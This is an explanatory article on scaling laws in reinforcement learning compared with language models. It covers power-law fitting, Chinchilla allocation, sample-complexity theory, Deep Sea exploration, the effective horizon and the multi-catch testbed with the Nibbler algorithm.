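# Scaling laws in reinforcement learning and how they compare with those of language models

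## Scaling laws and what reinforcement learning changes

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a machine-learning system will perform, or which training settings suit it best, from the resources used in training or the size of the problem. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their error falls along smooth curves as they get more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more text and more computation, so a developer can measure the curves on small training runs and use them to predict the results of larger ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and learns which actions earn more reward. This method produced the programs that beat the best human Go players, and developers now use it to train language models to reason.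 Researchers began asking more recently whether it follows equally regular laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) still described the field as lacking a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

### Fitting a power law and testing it

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have the form $y = a x^k$. The exponent $k$ sets how fast $y$ changes with $x$, and the coefficient $a$ is the value of $y$ when $x = 1$. Multiplying $x$ by ten always multiplies $y$ by $10^k$. Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log a + k \log x$, so a power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

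Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute ($C$) and end with errors ($L$) of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.60. The best straight-line fit to the logarithms gives $L = 3.99\,C^{-0.094}$, which is within 1% of all three points. Extended to 1,000 units, it predicts an error of 2.09. Testing that prediction requires doing the larger run. If that run ends at 2.14, its error is about 2% higher than predicted.

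The miss is small, but it fits a trend in which each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by a slightly smaller percentage than the one before, as it would if the error were approaching a floor. A formula with a floor, $L = 0.80 + 3.20\,C^{-0.125}$, runs exactly through the three original points and predicts 2.15 for the fourth. At 1,000 units the two formulas differ by 3%. At a million units they give 1.10 and 1.37, and the small runs can't establish which is right. Real fits behave the same way. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters, each fit using 128 runs, and found that they agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated further, because their estimates of the floor varied so much.

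### The basic laws for language models

The error in question is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a separate power law for each resource, valid when the other resources are plentiful:

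$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered, with the loss of a wide, shallow network differing by a few percent from that of a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters.

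Training compute ties the two resources together. It comes to roughly $C \approx 6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), so on a fixed budget a larger network gets less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to strike the balance. They trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

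with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The floor $E$ stands for the unpredictability of text itself. The middle term is the penalty for a finite network and the last is the penalty for finite training. To find the best network for a budget, substitute $D = C/6N$ and minimise over $N$. At the minimum $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, and it follows that

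$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

with an exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues put at 0.46.

They also reached the answer without assuming a formula for the loss, by what they called isoFLOP profiles. They fixed nine compute budgets and, at each one, trained networks of many sizes, giving every network as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotted against network size, the loss at one budget forms a valley, since small networks lack capacity and large ones run out of budget after too little text. The bottom of a parabola through the points marks the best size. A power law through the nine bottoms gave $N_{opt} \propto C^{0.49}$ and $D_{opt} \propto C^{0.51}$, so a hundredfold budget calls for a network about ten times larger and about ten times more text. (Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 for network size, which favours larger networks.)

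DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The fits implied that 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been better. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this prediction by spending the same compute on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller network for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

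### What a law can be for

Zheng and colleagues separate three questions that come up before a large training run:

- **Performance:** how good will the result be for this much compute?
- **Allocation:** how much of the compute should go to a larger network and how much to more data?
- **Hyperparameters:** which settings should the developer fix in advance, above all the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each correction)?

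Chinchilla-type laws leave out hyperparameters, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out, and these need their own fits. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fits one for the learning rate. For a network of 208 million parameters trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens, the best learning rate followed $\eta^* = 24.27\,T^{-0.32}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens, so doubling the tokens lowers the best learning rate by about a fifth.

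How accurate a scaling law must be depends on its use. A law for allocating compute can misjudge the best network size by a third and still be useful, because loss changes little near the minimum of an isoFLOP curve. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A law for forecasting performance must be more accurate, particularly when it is used to choose between two methods with similar results.

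A close fit is weak evidence for any of these uses. The formula with a floor in the example above matched its three points perfectly because it had three adjustable numbers. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) proposed measuring both the share of variance that a law explains among the runs used to fit it and its average relative error on larger runs left out of the fit. Some laws have low error on those larger runs. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law for particle-physics models on budgets of up to $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute, and the worst forecast was off by 0.66%. The fits in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) were less accurate. They captured the overall trend for two training recipes but put the budget at which one overtakes the other more than ten times too high.

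Chinchilla is a single prediction of this kind, about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Zheng and colleagues overlook it when they write that nobody validated the early language-model laws at larger scale. They also complain that most earlier reinforcement-learning studies fitted curves without checking them on larger runs. That complaint matters more here because it limits how far we can trust a fitted exponent.

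### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

At every step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes all or part of the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. For a robot in a maze, the state is its position, the actions are steps in four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Its return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high average return.

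Most methods discount later rewards, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its face value, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing. Stanford's *RL Basics* gives the rule of thumb that the horizon, the number of steps over which consequences matter, is about $1/(1-\gamma)$: 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second.

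A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The agent can learn it from single steps through temporal-difference (TD) learning. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts its estimate $V(s)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. In the maze with $\gamma = 0.9$, the square beside the exit ends up with a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start. A table with one entry per square is enough for a small maze, but a video game has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead, which is called function approximation.

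Most of the scaling evidence comes from three families of methods. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the return from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods learn a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which *A Survey of Optimization Methods from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2019) defines as estimating the current policy's value function. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. The third family, self-play with search, is used for board games and follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program plays against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move, using a network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favored and the actual result of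 the game.

### Four differences from predicting text

A language model's text corpus is fixed before training, but a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, and the states it encounters change with its policy. This makes the dataset size $D$ harder to interpret. A million steps by a robot that never leaves the first corridor of a maze provide less information than a million steps by one that explores. A larger network may change both which data the agent collects and how much it learns from them.

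The training target also changes during training. In text prediction the text fixes the correct next token, whereas in TD learning the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains the network's own estimate, which may be wrong and changes with every update. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the true values change too, since they depend on the policy, and the agent has to improve its policy while estimating its value.

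Language models are usually scored by cross-entropy, which reflects a slight improvement on any token, whereas reinforcement learning uses return, which depends on how a designer assigned rewards. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, a robot that learns to get nine tenths of the way through scores 0, the same as one that stands still, and its return jumps when it covers the last stretch. Zheng and colleagues found that a curve fitted to average return extrapolated poorly in Starpilot, a space shooter, and did not fit even the existing data in Craftax, a survival game. They had better results with Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Another substitute is intrinsic performance, which rates an agent by the least training compute needed to match it. Random variation between training runs also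 makes performance harder to measure. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation in language-model loss between runs with different random starting points at about 0.02, while Zheng and colleagues trained ten copies of every configuration in their isoFLOP experiments to get stable averages.

Finally, the agent may have to find the rewards before it can learn from them. For example, a corridor might have a reward at the far end and two choices at each step, one of which ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random gets through 10 steps about once in a thousand attempts, and through 20 steps about once in a million. Until it reaches the end, every reward is zero, so extra parameters don't help it learn. Language models trained to predict text don't have this problem, because every token provides a training signal. Some reinforcement learning tasks also suffer from it less than others. When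 an agent plays Go against itself, for instance, every game ends with a winner, however badly both sides play.

### The size of the problem

Studies of language-model scaling vary the parameters, data, compute and training settings, but mostly keep the task fixed. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, used the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens throughout and passages of 1,024 tokens in most runs. Many reinforcement-learning tasks, unlike English, come in different sizes. Go can be played on 9×9 or 19×19 boards, a simulated robot can have 6 joints or 60, and the corridor can be any length. Task size is therefore a fifth variable, and one can ask how many parameters, how much compute or what learning rate an agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance on a problem of size $d$, and how those needs grow with $d$.

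It matters a great deal whether the compute required grows with problem size $d$ as a power law or an exponential. If compute is proportional to $d^k$, doubling the size multiplies it by $2^k$, which more hardware may provide. If it is proportional to $2^d$, each added unit of size doubles it. Small experiments can easily fail to distinguish the two. At sizes 2, 3 and 4, $d^2$ gives 4, 9 and 16, while $2^d$ gives 4, 8 and 16, and ordinary noise between training runs would hide the difference. At size 20, they give 400 and 1,048,576.

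## What theory proves about problem size and exploration

Reinforcement-learning theory includes theorems about how much experience an agent needs as its task grows. Each theorem holds for every task of a stated kind, whereas a fitted scaling law describes particular training runs.

### Tasks small enough to tabulate

The sharpest results concern tasks with few enough states for an agent to keep a separate estimate for each one. Learning is easiest with what Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call a generative model: a simulator that the agent can query for any action in any state, as if it could put the maze robot down on any square. The number of queries it needs to find a nearly optimal policy is then, up to a constant factor,

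$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, so $SA$ is the number of entries in the table. The formula cubes the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy may fall short of the best possible return by at most $\varepsilon$ from any starting state, and $\delta$ is the probability of missing that target. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave this formula for estimating the value of every action. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved it for finding a policy at any accuracy, whereas earlier results had extra logarithmic factors or held only for small $\varepsilon$. Their simple method queries every action in every state equally often, records how often each next state follows, and computes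 the best policy as if these frequencies were exact. They also found gaps in an earlier proof that no method can do better, and gave a new proof for methods that fix their queries in advance.

As a scaling law, the formula has an exponent of 1 for the size of the table (ignoring the logarithm) and 3 for the horizon. The horizon exponent depends on how one measures error. A longer horizon raises the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ is stricter. If the permitted shortfall is instead a fixed fraction $f$ of that maximum, then $\varepsilon = f/(1-\gamma)$ and the main factor becomes $SA/((1-\gamma)f^2)$, which lowers the horizon exponent from 3 to 1 for the same task and algorithm.

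These bounds require far too many samples for most real tasks. Zurek and Chen's guarantee, which has an explicit constant of $37^2$, requires about $6 \times 10^{12}$ queries for a maze of 100 squares with four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 10% chance of failure. An agent that knew the maze was deterministic would need only 400, one for each action in each square, but the guarantee also has to cover tasks of the same size with unpredictable transitions. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound on the number of episodes that doesn't depend on the horizon, but it exceeds $10^{59}$ for a task with two states and two actions.

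The number of states is a poor measure of a task's size when the task has parts. Modayil and Abbas (2023), in *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data*, build large tasks by combining $n$ components with $d$ states each. This gives $d^n$ states, so a bound proportional to $S$ grows exponentially with $n$. Twenty components with ten states each give $10^{20}$ states. But if each component has its own actions and the rewards add up, an agent that knows this can solve the components separately, with only 200 component states in total. Modayil and Abbas also tested linked components whose structure the agent had to discover, and their algorithm's learning time still grew linearly with the number of observed features.

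### Deep Sea

With a simulator, a learner can sample from any state directly. An agent that learns online has to reach the state through its own actions, and this can be the hard part. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) isolated this difficulty in a grid called Deep Sea. The grid later became part of bsuite, a DeepMind collection of small diagnostic tasks introduced in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019).

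The grid has $N \times N$ squares. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row at every step, moving left or right. It has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from square to square. Each move right incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$. The only positive reward is 1, for moving right at all $N$ steps. Random actions achieve this with probability $2^{-N}$, so a randomly acting agent needs on average 1,024 episodes at $N = 10$, about a billion at $N = 30$ and about $10^{15}$ at $N = 50$. The table has only 2,500 states at $N = 50$, so the exponential growth comes from exploration rather than the size of the table.

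An agent that explores deliberately needs at most $N$ episodes. For example, it can assume that the far corner holds a reward until it learns otherwise, and remember which action moved it right on each square. In every episode it repeats the moves it knows, reaches a new square on the diagonal and learns which action moves it right from there. This requires planning several steps ahead. An agent that values only immediate information gives up early, because once it knows what both actions do on the first square, it learns nothing new immediately from another penalized move right.

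Osband, Doron and colleagues ran three neural-network agents on grids from $N = 10$ to $N = 50$ for 10,000 episodes each. The agents were DQN, a neural version of Q-learning that took a random action 5% of the time; A2C, an actor-critic method; and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several networks on different samples of the agent's experience and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. An agent passed on a grid if its average shortfall from the best return dropped below 0.9 in fewer than $2^N$ episodes, which is a lenient test. Only Bootstrapped DQN did well, and its learning times rose steadily up to the largest grid. It failed on large grids with fewer than ten networks, but thirty networks were not much better than ten.

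Ordinary agents can do worse than chance. In *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neither A2C nor DQN found the reward once in 10,000 episodes at $N = 10$, while Bootstrapped DQN missed it in only 169. Random actions would have found it at least once with a probability above 99.99%. The likely cause is the penalty of 0.001 for each move right, which taught the agents to avoid the only route to the reward. Their total returns correspond to about one move right per episode for A2C and two for DQN, compared with five for a random agent.

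Directed exploration replaces the exponential with a power law whose exponent depends on the algorithm. If a theorem limits an agent's total shortfall over $L$ episodes to $\sqrt{BL}$, the average shortfall drops below one half once $L$ exceeds $4B$, so learning time grows like $B$. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues proposed a table-based method that acts on randomly perturbed value estimates. For this method, $B$ is $H^3SA$ up to logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Deep Sea has $H = N$, $S = N^2$ and $A = 2$, which gives $N^5$. For UCRL2, an older method based on optimism, $S^2$ replaces $S$, giving $N^7$. Measured learning times broadly matched both rates. When the same researchers replaced the table with linear features that could represent the optimal values, learning time grew only as about $N^2$. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process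 Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, measured $N^{1.45}$ with a single neural network on grids up to $N = 50$. At that rate, learning time increases by a factor of less than 4 from $N = 20$ to $N = 50$, while random exploration's learning time increases by a factor of about a billion.

The compute that a randomly exploring agent needs to solve Deep Sea therefore grows exponentially with the size of the task. As in the corridor, a larger network doesn't help. An agent running a million episodes per second would take about 36 years on average to find the reward at $N = 50$, and each added row doubles the wait. This conclusion is stronger than a worst-case bound in one respect, because it concerns a known task and a known way of exploring. It doesn't extend to tasks that give useful rewards along the way.

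### Good features are not enough

Function approximation offers a way to avoid the table. Suppose that every action in every state has $d$ known features, and that its optimal value is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights everywhere. Given the correct values of $d$ suitably chosen actions, an agent could find the weights by solving $d$ linear equations. Nobody supplies those values, however, and Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that the difference can be enormous. Even with a simulator, any method that reliably finds good actions needs, on the hardest tasks of this kind, at least about

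$$\min\left(e^{cd},\; 2^{H}\right)$$

queries, where $c$ is a positive constant. The cost is exponential in the number of features or in the length of the episode, whichever is cheaper.

The proof constructs a task in which each state offers a huge number of actions whose feature vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, which is possible in high dimensions. The unknown weights match one of these vectors, so one action stands out and the rest look nearly identical. Testing the actions one by one could take exponentially many tries. An agent could instead start at the end of the episode, where the rewards are, and work backwards, but there the best action's advantage is exponentially small and hidden by random variation in the rewards.

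Stronger assumptions remove the barrier, and Weisz and colleagues list several:

- **No randomness:** if transitions and rewards are deterministic, a known method chooses badly in at most $d$ episodes.
- **Features that fit every policy:** if the features represent the values of all policies, and not just those of the best one, a polynomial number of queries is enough.
- **Simple dynamics:** the same is true if rewards are linear in the features and the transition probabilities have low rank, meaning roughly that a few hidden factors determine what happens next.
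- **A clear winner:** a polynomial number is also enough if the best action always beats the next best by a large enough margin.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) assumes deterministic transitions and features that can represent every policy's values, and gives an algorithm that is efficient in both samples and computation. Some of these positive results weaken when the features are only approximate. If $d$ features represent every policy's values to within an error $e$, an agent can efficiently find a policy within about $\sqrt{d}\,e$ of the best, but getting within order $e$ takes exponentially many samples.

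Deep Sea is deterministic, so the $N^2$ growth with linear features doesn't conflict with the lower bound. The bound means that the number of features doesn't determine how much experience a task requires, even if the features are perfect. Two tasks with 50 features each may differ exponentially in difficulty because only one has noisy rewards at the end.

### Testing the theory on deep agents

Many deep agents explore almost at random and still learn to play video games, so the worst case can't be typical. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked how well different bounds predict which tasks such agents can solve. They assembled 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen (a set of generated video games) and MiniGrid (a set of grid worlds), with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. To calculate the bounds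 exactly, they enumerated every state, tens of millions in some cases. Within 5 million steps, DQN found an optimal policy in 117 tasks and PPO, an actor-critic method, in 95.

In 104 of the tasks, an agent can act optimally by always picking the action that would have the highest expected return if it acted randomly from then on. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon generalises this property. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each one with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this $m$ times to get an average return. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, this takes $T^2A^km$ steps in total, which can be written as

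$$T^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of $H_{\text{eff}}$ at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the worst case, an agent must try about half of all $A^T$ action sequences. The effective horizon implies about as much search as this worst case if only one sequence earns a reward, as in Deep Sea. The effective horizon is short if every correct action earns a reward, even if all of those rewards arrive at the end, because taking random actions after the first one still shows which first action is better.

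For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions in this version, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about $2 \times 10^8$ steps, compared with $10^{25}$ for the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the whole collection, the predictions for PPO compare as follows:

| Predictor of PPO's learning time | Rank correlation | Median factor of error | Correct predictions of success |
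|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $T\lceil A^T/2 \rceil$ | 0.24 | $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 63% |
| Table size times episode length, $SAT$ | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon, $T^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured learning time | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Guessing that PPO always succeeds would be right 61% of the time, and the worst-case bound adds almost nothing to that guess. The bound based on table size is often close in absolute terms, but it ranks the tasks poorly by difficulty. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of problem size in these games. The effective horizon ranks the tasks about as well as a second deep agent does.

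The 86% figure somewhat overstates the measure's accuracy, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the threshold between predicted success and failure that worked best on the same tasks. The measure was worse at predicting how much extra intermediate rewards would speed up learning. Its correlations were 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while an older bound reached 0.70 for DQN. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation from one state to similar ones, which is a main reason for using a neural network. Calculating it requires the full table of states, so it can be used to explain results on tasks whose states can all be listed, but not to forecast results on large tasks.

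In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues made tasks random by giving each action a 25% chance of repeating the previous one. They built an algorithm that explores at random and then fits a neural network to the results. The algorithm did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both of them solved, and it never succeeded where both failed. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers the explanation that deep agents may approximate a policy made by conditioning a model of existing behaviour on success. Its direct comparison with the effective horizon uses only small deterministic tasks.

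Theory is less developed for more general settings. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, found little or no work connecting provably efficient exploration with the heuristics that deep agents use. Chen and colleagues write that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and their monograph mainly covers tabular problems.

### Comparing a bound with a measured exponent

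An upper bound limits how steeply learning time can grow for one algorithm on tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions. The measured curve may be much flatter, as with the maze that needs 400 queries. A lower bound for a class of tasks means that some task in the class is at least that hard, but the experimenter may have chosen an easy one. Finding linear growth in an experiment is therefore consistent with a theory that allows exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the next family of tasks will behave the same way.

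Theory is more useful as a warning about extrapolation. On Deep Sea grids of size 5, 6, 7 and 8, random exploration takes 32, 64, 128 and 256 episodes on average. A power law through the first and last averages has an exponent of 4.4 and misses the middle two by about 12%. The number of episodes varies between runs, with a standard deviation about equal to its average, so an experimenter would need about 70 runs per grid even to reduce the standard error to 12%. At $N = 30$, the power law predicts about 89,000 episodes, while the true average is over a billion.

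To test whether a power law fitted to small problems will hold for larger ones, researchers can measure how often an untrained agent earns any reward as the problem grows. This takes less compute than more runs on small grids. If the rate falls exponentially, the power law will fail at larger sizes unless the agent explores deliberately.

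## A synthetic testbed with adjustable dimension

In November 2023 Modayil and Abbas published an early direct test of how a deep agent's learning time grows with task size. Their environment, multi-catch, comes in any size, and an agent that acts at random earns rewards about equally often at every size. Exploration is therefore about as easy on a large instance as on a small one, so the experiment isolates another difficulty of large tasks, working out which of many inputs belong together.

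Most agents avoid this difficulty because their designers build knowledge of the inputs into the network. A network for video games usually has convolutional layers, which combine each pixel with its neighbours, since nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object. The order of the inputs gives no such information when they are readings from thousands of neurons or voltages in a circuit. Modayil and Abbas call these observations unstructured, and they wanted one algorithm that could learn from them at many sizes.

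### Building multi-catch

The testbed builds on Catch, a small game from the same bsuite collection as Deep Sea. A ball appears at the top of a board with 10 rows and 5 columns and falls one row per step. The agent can move a paddle left or right along the bottom row or leave it in place. The reward is 1 for catching the ball and −1 for missing it. The observation has one bit for each of the 50 squares, and only the bits for the ball's and the paddle's squares are on.

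Modayil and Abbas turned this game into a large task in six steps:

1. They removed the end of the episode. After a catch or a miss the ball waits off the board, and at each step it has a 20% chance of dropping in again. Three extra bits mark a waiting ball, a catch and a miss.
2. They added a "hot" bit, which determines whether a ball counts. A board may become hot when a ball enters, and it then stays hot until the reward arrives. On a cold board, catches and misses earn nothing.
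3. They delayed the reward. A catch on a hot board switches on a "plus" bit and a miss switches on a "minus" bit. That bit stays on for about five steps on average, and then the agent receives +1 or −1. Each board now has 56 bits.
4. They ran $n$ boards side by side, with $n$ between 2 and 128. The balls fall independently, and the agent receives the sum of the rewards.
5. They gave all the boards one shared action. If the agent chooses "left", every paddle moves left, except that each paddle has a 20% chance of moving at random instead. Without this noise, all the paddles would move in step.
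6. They shuffled the $56n$ bits into a fixed random order. At 128 boards the agent sees 7,168 bits, with no indication of which ones come from the same board.

An entering ball makes its board hot with probability $2/n$. Larger instances have more balls, but a smaller share of them count toward the reward, so the reward rate stays roughly level. A ball takes about 16 steps to complete its cycle, or 21 if the board is hot, so there is one reward, positive or negative, every 8 to 11 steps at any size. Only about one hot ball is falling at a time. If all the boards in a 128-board instance were hot, the single action would have to serve around 60 falling balls at once, and moving toward some would mean moving away from others.

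### Why tables and linear features fail

One board has roughly 500 states while its ball is falling: 50 positions for the ball, 5 for the paddle, and hot or cold. Two boards have 250,000 combinations of states, and eight have about $4 \times 10^{21}$, far too many to store in a table.

A linear value estimate needs only one weight per bit, but it can't represent the hot bit's effect. In a simplified board with two bits, one is on when the board is hot and the other is on when the paddle is under the ball. The value should be 0 on a cold board, and on a hot board it should be +1 if the paddle is under the ball and −1 if it isn't. A linear estimate adds a fixed weight for each bit that is on. Since the paddle bit makes no difference on a cold board, its weight has to be 0, so it can't affect the estimate on a hot board either. The agent needs a feature that depends on the combination of the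 two bits, which the hidden units of a neural network can provide.

The difficulty is finding the right combinations of bits. With 32 boards there are 1,792 bits and about 1.6 million pairs of bits, of which only 3% lie on the same board. This share falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of boards $n$ grows.

Most of this difficulty would disappear if the agent knew which bits belonged together. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) proves a bound on the number of samples needed for tasks that split into known parts. The bound is almost proportional to the number needed for the largest part alone. In one example, the number of samples needed falls to the tenth root of the size of the full table. Multi-catch also splits into parts, but the agent has to discover the split from experience.

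### Time to threshold and the doubling ratio

To compare sizes, Modayil and Abbas measured how long an agent takes to reach a fixed level of average reward and stay there:

$$T(n) = \min\{\,t : \bar r_{t'} \ge r_{\text{thresh}} \ \text{for all}\ t' \ge t\,\}$$

Here $\bar r_{t'}$ is the expected reward at step $t'$ on an instance with $n$ boards. Zero is a natural threshold, because an agent with a positive average reward catches more hot balls than it misses. The doubling ratio is then

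$$D(n) = \frac{T(2n)}{T(n)}$$

Suppose an agent reaches the threshold after 3 million steps with 8 boards, 6 million with 16 and 12 million with 32. Its doubling ratio is 2 both times. If another agent takes 3, 9 and 54 million steps, its ratio rises from 3 to 6. For a power law $T = a n^k$, the ratio is $2^k$ at every size, so a constant ratio of 2 means an exponent of 1, and a constant 4 means an exponent of 2. If learning time grew like $2^n$, the ratio would also be $2^n$, or 256 at 8 boards. For an algorithm with fixed resources, Modayil and Abbas expected the ratio to become infinite at some size, because the agent would no longer reach the threshold.

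Small errors in the ratio compound over a wide range. Going from 2 to 128 boards takes six doublings, so a ratio of 2.0 multiplies learning time by 64, while a ratio of 2.2 multiplies it by 113. The corresponding exponents are 1 and 1.14.

### How Nibbler groups the inputs

Modayil and Abbas designed an algorithm called Nibbler to find the hidden groups. It first learns to predict the next reward as a weighted sum of all the bits, then picks the $2n$ bits with the largest weights. In multi-catch, these are likely to be the plus and minus bits, since one of them always comes on before a reward.

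For each of these bits, Nibbler predicts how much the bit will be on in the near future if the agent keeps behaving as it does now, with later steps discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Researchers call this kind of prediction a general value function because it is a value function with another signal in place of the reward. A second weighted sum over all the bits gives a rough prediction, and Nibbler keeps the 82 bits with the largest weights. Since the boards run independently, only bits on the same board help to predict a plus bit.

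The 82 bits feed a small network with 256 hidden units, which learns to make the same prediction more accurately. The hidden units can respond to combinations such as a hot board with the paddle under the ball. A final linear learner estimates the value of each action from all the hidden units and the original bits, but the agent never uses the network's prediction. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. All these parts learn simultaneously, one step of experience at a time, and the choice of bits can change throughout training.

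This design needs far fewer weights than a fully connected network. Suppose each of $n$ boards has $c$ bits and needs $d$ hidden units. If the designer knows the groups, $n$ separate small networks need $ndc$ weights between inputs and hidden units. A fully connected network, which links every bit to every hidden unit, needs $nc \times nd = n^2dc$. Nibbler's small networks need $2n \times 82 \times 256$ weights, which grows in proportion to $n$. Choosing the 82 bits for each prediction also requires a weight for every bit, or $2n \times 56n$ in total. The number of these selection weights grows as $n^2$, but it stays below the number in the small networks up to about 375 boards.

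The table shows these totals beside those of a fully connected network with the same number of hidden units:

| Boards | Observed bits | Hidden units | Nibbler's input weights | Fully connected input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 448 | 4,096 | 0.34 million | 1.8 million |
| 32 | 1,792 | 16,384 | 1.5 million | 29 million |
| 128 | 7,168 | 65,536 | 7.2 million | 470 million |

### Results up to 128 boards

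The main experiment compared Nibbler with Q-learning, QV-learning and Rainbow. QV-learning is related to Q-learning but also estimates the value of each state, and both had 256 hidden units. Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements and reuses stored experience, had a shared layer of 256 units followed by layers of 512.

All four learned a good policy with up to 8 boards. Rainbow did best on the smaller instances, partly because it didn't have to take a random action 10% of the time. By 128 boards, only Nibbler still performed well. Its doubling ratio stayed near 2, so its learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of boards, while the curves of the other three bent upward. Modayil and Abbas describe Nibbler's growth as nearly linear over the tested range and don't fit an exponent.

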